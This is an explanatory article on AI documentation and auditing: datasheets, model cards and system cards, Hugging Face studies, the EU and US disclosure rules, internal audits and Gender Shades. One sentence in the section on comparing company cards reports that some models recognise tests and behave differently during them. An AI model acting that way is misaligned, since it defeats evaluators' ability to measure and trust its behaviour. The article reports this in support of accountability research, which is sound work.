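# Datasheets, Model Cards and the Auditing of AI Systems

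## What datasheets and model cards record

Datasheets and model cards are documents in which developers of machine-learning systems describe what they have built. A datasheet records why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card records a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Researchers, most of them at Microsoft and Google, proposed both in 2018. By 2025 each proposal had more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). The documents are part of a wider effort to hold AI developers to account. That effort also includes audits, in which a developer's own staff or outsiders check a system against stated standards and can use both documents as evidence.

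A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. These examples, called training data, might be thousands of photographs, each labelled "smiling" or "not smiling". A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its guesses match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on evaluation data, which are examples they kept out of training. A model that sorts things into two classes can make two kinds of mistake. In this example, a false positive is an unsmiling face that the model classifies as smiling, and a false negative is a smiling face that it classifies as not smiling.

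The engineer who trains a model often had no part in collecting the data, and the company that buys the model usually had no part in either. Until 2018 the field had no standard form for telling users what a dataset or model was fit for. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) showed the consequences in a survey of more than 200 datasets used to study whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly. The third most popular, German Credit, appeared in 35 of the articles examined, and many researchers had used it to measure bias by sex. They had overlooked documentation showing that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues call the accumulated shortfall a "documentation debt", which includes both datasets that nobody has described properly and descriptions that, as with German Credit, never reached the people who needed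 them.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models its datasheets on those used in electronics. A manufacturer that sells a capacitor supplies a sheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The 2020 text explains that buyers need this information because seemingly trivial variations in a single component can have serious consequences in a larger system. A bias in a dataset can spread through a machine-learning system in the same way.

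The analogy with electronics is weaker when it comes to standards. Electronics datasheets rely on international standards for testing components, which nearly 20,000 experts help write. Datasets had no comparable standards in 2018, and *TEDI* (2025), a framework for comparing dataset documentation, notes that there is still no global standard for what such documentation must include.

The datasheet itself is a list of more than fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

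| Group | Typical question, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who funded the dataset, and for what task? |
| Composition | How many items does it hold, and do they represent the larger set they come from? |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data know of the collection and consent to it? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? |
| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use the dataset? |
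| Distribution | Do licences, fees or export controls restrict it? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users hear about corrections? |

Dataset creators should read the datasheet questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. They answer the questions on composition and collection once collection is complete, those on preprocessing after cleaning and labelling, and those on distribution and maintenance before they share the dataset with anyone, including colleagues in the same company. If a team knows in advance that it will have to record how it obtained consent, it can still obtain it, which is mostly impossible after it has downloaded a million photographs.

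Software could fill in many fields of a datasheet, such as the number of items, but Gebru and colleagues rejected automation because the main purpose of the exercise for dataset creators is to make them think. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies of their use, and found that practitioners frequently want to automate as much of the work as they can. Software cannot easily record the reasons behind a design decision, which readers often need in order to judge possible harm. Winecoff and Bogen note that the parts people must write by hand are also the most likely to go out of date.

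"Datasheets for Datasets" describes how its questions were tested and revised. The authors wrote practice datasheets for two well-known datasets, then tried the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Yes/no answers told readers too little, so the authors reworded the questions to draw out descriptions. Product teams also tended to avoid a separate section headed "Legal and Ethical Considerations". The authors moved its questions into the stages where they arise, placing consent with the other questions about collection, and teams were then more likely to answer. Prompted by lawyers, the authors also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones that bear on compliance, because engineers are in no position to give legal rulings. Readers who want to know whether a dataset is lawful therefore have to work it out from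 the facts.

### A datasheet for a collection of faces

One of the practice datasheets, which appears in full in the 2020 text, covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. The collection became a common test for face recognition. If a chain of shops wanted software to spot known shoplifters, and a vendor advertised high accuracy on this dataset, the datasheet would give the chain several reasons to hesitate.

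The creators built the dataset for pair matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Other researchers have devised ways to use the images for a different task, picking one face out of a long list of suspects. An automatic face detector selected the pictures from online news stories, and it left few side views and few faces seen from below or from above, where shop cameras are usually mounted. The set also has few images in very poor light.

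The people in the pictures are also unlike most shops' customers. Men make up 77.5 per cent of them and women 22.5 per cent; 83.5 per cent are white, 8.47 per cent Black and 8.03 per cent Asian. Only 1.57 per cent are aged 20 or under. An accuracy figure from this dataset therefore mostly reflects performance on white men over 20, and the software could do much worse on young Black women without lowering the advertised figure much. The datasheet also records that the people pictured did not consent to the use of their images, and it advises against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement.

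This information is useful, and a buyer would find little of it in an advertisement, but the datasheet has weaknesses. It describes the risk of future harm as minimal because the data was already public, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about law enforcement. The answer on ethical review is "Unknown". The text gives 5,749 individuals but the summary table gives 5,649. The first figure is right, since 1,680 people have several pictures and 4,069 have one. The most revealing figures, on race, sex and age, come from a 2014 study in which crowd workers judged each face by eye. A datasheet written when the dataset came out in 2007 would have lacked them. Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it unusually well, so datasheets for most older datasets would have more blanks.

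### Model cards and disaggregated evaluation

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion to the datasheet that covers how a trained model performs, which a datasheet does not cover. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. *Model details* records who made the model, when, which version it is and what type. *Intended use* covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and also the uses that are out of scope, an idea that comes from warning labels on food and toys. *Factors* lists whatever might make performance vary, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting, and explains any difference between the factors that matter and the factors tested. *Metrics* gives the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them. *Evaluation data* and *training data* describe the datasets, and *quantitative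 analyses* gives the results. The last two sections are *ethical considerations* and *caveats and recommendations*.

Its results set a model card apart from a product leaflet. Mitchell and colleagues call for disaggregated evaluation, meaning separate results for each group or condition and for combinations of them. An invented example shows why. A clinic tests a disease-detection model on 1,000 patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, one patient in five has the disease. The table shows the model's hits and misses in a layout called a confusion matrix.

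| Invented data | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Accuracy | Share of ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 171 | 9 | 18 | 702 | 97% | 5% |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 | 86% | 50% |
| All patients | 181 | 19 | 22 | 778 | 95.9% | 9.5% |

A brochure could truthfully advertise 95.9 per cent accuracy even though the model misses half of the ill patients in group B. The average hides this because group B makes up only a tenth of the patients. Even group B's own accuracy of 86 per cent looks tolerable, because most of its patients are healthy and the model clears them correctly. The main practical difficulty is that subgroup samples can be small. Group B has just 20 ill patients, so the true share of misses could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals to show this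 uncertainty.

A table like this one gives four error rates. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model misses (19 of 200 for all patients), and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags (22 of 800). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who were healthy (22 of 203), and the false omission rate is the share of cleared patients who were ill (19 of 797). People disagree about which rate matters. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of surveillance, where those who run the system may care most about a low false negative rate, and those under watch about a low false positive rate. The paper advises developers to publish all four rates and say which ones they prioritized. Some formal definitions of fairness require certain of these rates to be equal across groups. "Equality of opportunity", for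 instance, requires the same false negative rate in every group.

Combinations of groups need their own figures because a model can look acceptable for women overall and for Black people overall and still fail Black women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors as an example. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

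### The smile detector and the toxicity filter

One of the paper's two finished cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs, which the researchers trained and tested on CelebA, a public set of celebrity pictures. The card's intended uses include drawing cartoon smiles on photographs for fun, describing images to blind people and finding smiling pictures in an album. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the training images judged only how the faces looked.

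The model gives each face a score, and the developers counted any score above 0.5 as a smile. At that threshold, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14, but the results were less even across age and sex. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so the model was wrong unusually often when it classified an older man as smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, which means the model also missed more of their smiles. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests further training on pictures of older men.

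A high false discovery rate for one group can mean that the model classifies that group's faces less accurately, or only that fewer of the group's pictures show smiles. If a model has a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent for every group, about 5 per cent of its "smiling" predictions will be wrong in a group where half the pictures show smiles, and about 18 per cent in a group where a fifth do. Readers need the other rates to tell which explanation is right, which is a good reason to print all four. However, the card's definition of the false discovery and false omission rates is muddled, and a reader without training in statistics would struggle with it.

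The card cites the Gender Shades study of commercial face classifiers and lists race and skin type as factors that probably matter. It reports no results for either because CelebA has no labels for them.

The other card describes TOXICITY, a classifier that Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed in 2017 to estimate how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Jigsaw meant it to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, and the card excludes fully automatic moderation from the intended uses. Researchers tested the classifier by inserting words for different identities into the same template sentences, some toxic and some harmless, and measuring how well the scores separated the two kinds of sentence for each word. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Results were far more even across terms in Version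 5, after the developers had worked to reduce the bias.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a card needs updating with every release, and they suggest that routine cards might have let the developers catch the problem earlier. That is plausible, but the case does not show it. Users had noticed the fault in version 1 and the developers had mitigated it before the card appeared, so the card recorded a repair that resulted from complaints and internal work.

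### Whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice

In July 2020, Karen Boyd tested part of the theory in an experiment, reported in the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) and in a 2021 paper. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a deliberately troubling assignment, in which a national jewellery chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and pick out suspicious behaviour. All the participants received a sample of 171 face images, about 71 per cent of them of men and 89 per cent of people who appeared white. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked, without knowing that the study was about ethics, and then answered questions that gradually led to that subject.

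Ten of the 11 participants who had a datasheet opened it without encouragement. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Four of those seven first did so with the datasheet in front of them. One participant read the whole datasheet in order, joking several times that the contents did not matter for the job. The participant then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, saw that the answer was no, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

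The result is weak evidence that datasheets work as hoped. With groups this small, a difference of seven against four could easily arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.22, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The datasheet also stated that the images were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication, so some participants may only have repeated what they had just read. In three of the six times the datasheet prompted a concern, however, the passage was about technical matters, such as how the images were selected. The sessions took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds, and the sample included no Black participants.

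Boyd's interview questions also prompted all 12 participants without a datasheet to name at least one ethical problem. The only participant who named none had a datasheet but never read it.

Winecoff and Bogen read the experiment as showing that participants with and without the datasheet struggled to arrive at a concrete plan for fixing the problems they noticed. Four participants proposed replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet, which is perhaps the most encouraging detail in the study. But participants disagreed about what a fair dataset would look like. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some wanted it to match the American population, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. One engineer planned to darken the skin in existing photographs.

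### What the authors conceded

Neither team claimed that its document proves anything. Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2020 that datasheets are not meant to serve as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Nobody checks the answers, and the creators of a dataset cannot foresee every use of it. They often cannot look for bias either, because they lack the demographic labels, sometimes for good privacy reasons. Companies would have to pay for the time it takes to fill in the sheet, and honest answers can expose them to legal risk, which is greatest for the developers with the most to disclose.

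Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not. Their format lets a company withhold proprietary techniques and give only basic information about training data that it wants to keep private, as the toxicity card does. A developer could also follow the whole template and still choose the groups, test data and threshold that make the model look good. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to be used alongside adversarial testing (in which people try to make a system fail), better channels for user complaints, and third-party audits.

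## How companies and regulators have used model documentation

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a trained model for others to download, adopted model cards as its standard way to describe models and issued guidelines for writing them. Nobody reviews the cards before they appear, so the site shows what developers write when they are free to leave things out.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

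*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43 per cent) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used software to identify each card's sections by keyword, so their percentages measure how often a section appears but not its quality.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
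|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |
| Average length of card | 191 words | 521 words |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model. Fewer than one card in five had a section on limitations and fewer than one in six had a section on evaluation, although test results and limits were the main point of the original proposal. The evaluation sections usually gave one figure for a whole test set, so few developers had adopted the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues asked for. Over time, sections on training and environmental impact became more common, while the others, including those on limitations and evaluation, became rarer.

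The growth in environmental reporting came mostly from automation. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 used standard text inserted by model-building software. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation for datasheets, but on Hugging Face very few people reported carbon emissions without it. Popular models had fuller cards, though not always more informative ones. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not meant for production use, which gives readers no idea when the model fails.

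Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a better card makes people use a model more. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of 100 words or fewer, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team measured how weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to control for anything that affects all models at once, such as a general rise in traffic.

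The 16 models that received cards in the week of 14 November 2022 gained 29 per cent in weekly downloads, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10.6 to 47.5 per cent, while the comparison models showed no significant change. But the 26 models that received cards a week earlier gained only 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for their comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier group, but this is not very convincing, since the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The study's abstract reports a moderate link between cards and downloads, but the larger group showed none. Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success, because a card should sometimes persuade people not to use a model.

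### Dataset descriptions on four repositories

Descriptions of datasets had similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), which first appeared at a 2023 conference, examined 25 popular datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. The researchers checked each dataset's download page against a list of yes/no items drawn largely from "Datasheets for Datasets". Very few pages covered more than half of the items that applied to them.

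Nearly all the pages described the data and explained how other people had used it. Sixty-two of the 100 pages recommended uses, but only two named a use to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two included information on whether those people had consented. One page mentioned ethical review, and no page analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it or listed corrections to errors. The researchers looked only at the download page and did not count answers in accompanying research papers, so they found less information than a full search would have, but many users will not look further than that page either.

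The design of each site had a large effect on what its pages documented. Every OpenML and UC Irvine page in the sample gave the licence and terms of use, compared with 68 per cent on Kaggle and 48 per cent on Hugging Face. Every Hugging Face page had information about updates, but no OpenML or UC Irvine page did. Rondina and colleagues attribute many such differences to the fields that each site builds into its pages. If so, a site could get more answers about consent by adding a field for it, although people may fill in a required field carelessly.

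### System cards

The companies that train the most capable models now publish system cards, which are much longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or about 60 pages. That is some 160 times the length of the average Hugging Face card in 2022.

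System cards also differ from model cards in what they cover. The smile detector's model card reported how often one model made mistakes about different groups of people. A system card covers a whole product, and much of it concerns what people might deliberately do with that product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the system card for an image generator, explains that the new version produces more realistic images than the previous one. Without safeguards, people could use it to make more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual images of real people. The card then describes the safeguards, which work on both the user's written request and the image. Some of them are separate classifiers that help to block harmful content.

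System cards differ from model cards in their readers as well as their subject. A model card was meant to help someone decide whether a model suited a particular job. A system card is closer to a company's case for releasing a product, and people outside the company read it to judge whether that case is sound. Few ordinary customers will read a 30,000-word card. Campsie and colleagues cite the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of individual cards are often book-length, as a sign of how hard the documents have become to follow.

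### How much companies disclose

The broadest measure of company openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and other institutions started in 2023. It scores developers out of 100 on whether they disclose specific facts about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. In that latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

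Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added harder questions, including some on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because in 2024 the researchers invited companies to submit previously unpublished information. Companies have disclosed little about training data throughout, and in 2025 it was again among the subjects they disclosed least about, along with computing power and the effects of models after release. A datasheet would cover some of this, but longer system cards have not supplied the missing information.

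Chinese developers publish safety test results even less often. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to a specific model for 31 of them. Only nine models had such results at or before launch, when they would have been most useful to potential adopters. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

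The count has no American comparison group, includes years when few developers anywhere published safety results, and treats every release alike, whether or not the model was a company's most capable. The companies also differ. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company assessments by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

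Companies may also have run tests that they kept private, and outsiders have tested some of the models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes work by CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have identified serious risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results don't name the models, so readers often can't tell which ones to avoid.

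### What regulators require

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires some documentation from companies that offer general-purpose models. These models can do a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine companies for breaches from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

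Companies can record most of the required information in the Model Documentation Form, a template in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The form marks who may receive each item. Firms that build the model into their own products get information on what it can and cannot do, and on the type and origin of its training data. Regulators can ask for more, including how much data the company used, how it selected the data and checked for bias, and how much computing power and energy it used in training. Companies don't have to publish any of this, though the code encourages them to consider it.

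The public does get a summary of the training data, which follows another template from July 2025. A company must name the main public datasets it used and list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. Other answers are very coarse. For example, a company reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A newspaper may be able to find out that a developer scraped its website, but not which articles the developer used. The summary also doesn't include test results by group.

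A US rule on health software came much closer to the original model card. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in January 2024 for companies that want federal certification of their electronic health record software. From 1 January 2025, they had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a model that estimates which patients are likely to develop sepsis. The attributes include the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, whether it takes race as an input, how well the training data represents the intended patients, and measures of accuracy and fairness. Most of them would fit into one of a model card's nine sections.

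Only selected users at the hospital or clinic that runs the software can see these attributes. Patients and the public see only a summary of how the company manages the risks of its predictive tools. The rule also lets companies mark some items as unavailable, including tests on data from outside sources. These tests are among the most valuable items for a hospital, because a model that works where its developers trained it can do much worse on other patients.

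In December 2025 the department proposed to remove the source attributes as part of a wider effort to cut regulation, and took public comments until 27 February 2026. Under the proposal, a company could keep its software certified without giving hospitals this information. Hospitals could still ask for it in their contracts, but a small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital chain. The EU's duties are more secure in law, but companies have to show most of the detail only if regulators ask for it.

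### Whether outsiders can use what companies disclose

Companies choose much of what goes into their voluntary documents, including the findings of outsiders. OpenAI publishes excerpts from external testers' reports in its system cards but has the final say over the content, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). If a card does not mention a problem, a reader cannot tell whether the testers looked for it and found nothing, never looked, or found something that the company left out.

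Companies are difficult to compare even when they disclose a lot. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and that companies often test different things. Even when two cards use the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the companies may have used different versions of it or given their models different tools or different amounts of time to reason. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic has reported this in its own models and acknowledges that it lowers confidence in the results.

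Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first decide who a report is for. Investors want to know about financial risk, governments about effects on society, and safety researchers about the model itself, and one document will not satisfy all of them. Both writers come from corporate sustainability reporting and recommend its principles, such as standard formats and a regular schedule. They also have a stake in this advice, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Still, their point about readers fits the evidence from the US health rule, which was written for a specific reader and required the facts that reader would need.

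A narrow document with a definite reader can be much more useful. One example is the model card for a classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to look for images of child sexual abuse. Many platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, while a classifier tries to spot images that nobody has identified before. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) is of the older kind, with sections on data, intended uses, performance by demographic group and known limitations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier is free to approved organisations, which must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. ROOST makes the free review software that OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch.

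According to OpenAI's model card, the classifier's main signal caught 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They argue that fear of criticism and legal liability has kept other developers from publishing such figures, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better.

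Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, is one of the five authors, and two others, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have held senior posts at ROOST. None of the three is a disinterested judge of this card, but their case rests on a figure that any reader can look up. A moderation team that knows from this figure how many images the classifier misses can send more borderline cases to human reviewers, though it will also flag more innocent pictures. Campaigners can ask OpenAI for the same figure next year and ask its competitors for theirs.

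The figure is hard to check independently. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted material from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so independent researchers cannot simply collect their own and repeat the test. Rodriguez and colleagues also caution that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real ones, and that US racial categories do not measure how people look. An organisation with lawful access to the images would have to run the classifier again to verify the published figures.

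## Audits from inside and outside the company

Auditors check an AI system, or the way a company built it, against a stated standard, whereas nobody has to check a datasheet or a model card. The standard may be a law, a technical specification or the company's own principles, and the choice limits what the audit can find. In summer 2020, for example, researchers at Northeastern University audited the source code of pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a web page on this work, they mainly asked whether the code correctly applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. The rule does not cover how well people do the job, so software that picks poor employees could pass.

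Audits also differ in who pays, what the auditors can examine and who reads the findings. The table gives the usual arrangements.

| Kind of audit | Who pays | Usual access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company, as the auditors' employer | Code, training data, documents and staff | Managers and product teams, unless the company publishes it |
| Paid contractor | The company, under a contract | Whatever the contract allows | The company, and others if the contract permits |
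| Independent outsider | A university, charity, newspaper or government | The product as customers get it | Anyone, if the auditor publishes |

Some audits have features of both internal and external ones. The Northeastern team came from outside pymetrics but could read its source code, which few outsiders get to see. Contractors may also have good access, but a company that dislikes their findings can hire other auditors next time.

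### The five stages of an internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing an AI product from inside the company before launch. Most of the nine authors worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had led the model card and datasheet proposals. Outsiders usually test a product once it is on sale, when it may already have harmed people, and they see only its outputs. Employees can examine the training data and unfinished versions, and advise the company to drop the product.

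The procedure is called SMACTR, after the initials of its stages. An "artifact" here is a document from the development process.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and how, and begin a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings, system overview |
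| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's documents and look for gaps | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes with the product team | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report |

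Raji and colleagues borrowed several of these tools from older industries. The list of possible failures comes from aerospace, where engineers work through the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to record how they developed each product. A later reader can use the file to reconstruct who decided what, and when. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or, sometimes, require the product team to do so.

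The paper describes two invented clients of an invented consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five principles, including safety, privacy and non-discrimination. One client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the auditors expect little harm beyond annoying or excluding some customers. During mapping, they identify people the booth might fail, such as autistic people and those whose culture favours a serious face in photographs. They then collect the smile detector's model card and note the risk that someone will mistake a smile for happiness. In testing, they find that the detector performs worse for some under-represented groups, and the use of face images raises a privacy concern. Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on, display a notice about image storage,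 and then approve the product.

The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. A false positive could separate a family that might have recovered, and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors test the model on a varied set of profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. The tool also relies on sensitive data about children. Changing the tool's screen or settings would not solve problems this serious, so Company X might delay or cancel the project.

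These outcomes are plausible, but both cases are invented, so they are not evidence that a real company would give up a contract on its auditors' advice. The procedure also leaves open the difficult question of how large a gap is acceptable if the screening tool misses more abuse in one group than in another. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define a threshold for tolerable risk, and they suggest that similar standards could be developed for ethics, but they do not propose one.

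### Auditors who depend on their employer

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors find it hard to stay independent because they share an interest with the organisation they audit. They warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management". Industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals have long used internal audits to control risk, but they also have other checks.

Within thirteen months of the paper's presentation, Gebru and Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team together, had both left in disputes with the company. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). Google had asked her to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models, a technology important to its business.

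Gebru and Google gave different accounts of her departure. Gebru said that managers had called one of her messages "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and dismissed her immediately, according to Fortune (2020). Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. Dean also said that the paper had not met Google's standard for publication and that Gebru had set conditions for staying, The Next Web reported. Fortune (2021) noted that Gebru linked her departure to both the paper and questions she had raised about the treatment of Black employees.

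Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said a review had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that Gebru's firing had been traumatic for the whole team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma", according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021).

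The departures show how much internal critics depend on their employer. Google could ask its own researchers to withdraw a critical paper, and within three months the team had lost both its leaders. An internal auditor with an unwelcome finding would be in much the same position. However, neither dispute concerned an internal audit of a product, so the departures do not show that Google suppressed one.

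### Gender Shades and the follow-up test

Outside auditors can publish without the company's permission. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin type. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through each service as an ordinary customer could.

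Overall, the services classified 87.9 to 93.7 per cent of the faces correctly, but they misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* includes separate results for South Africa to check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. The South African photographs were of consistent quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Among them, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

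The researchers sent their findings to the companies before publication, then publicly named the companies in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos.

| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
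| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not in first study) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not in first study) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

The three companies in the first study had all released new versions within seven months. This is strong evidence that they could reduce the gap quickly without making the services worse for everyone else, but weaker evidence that the audit prompted them to. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so it probably had some influence. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru had also chosen the first three companies for reasons such as market share, not at random, so the two groups may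 have differed in other ways.

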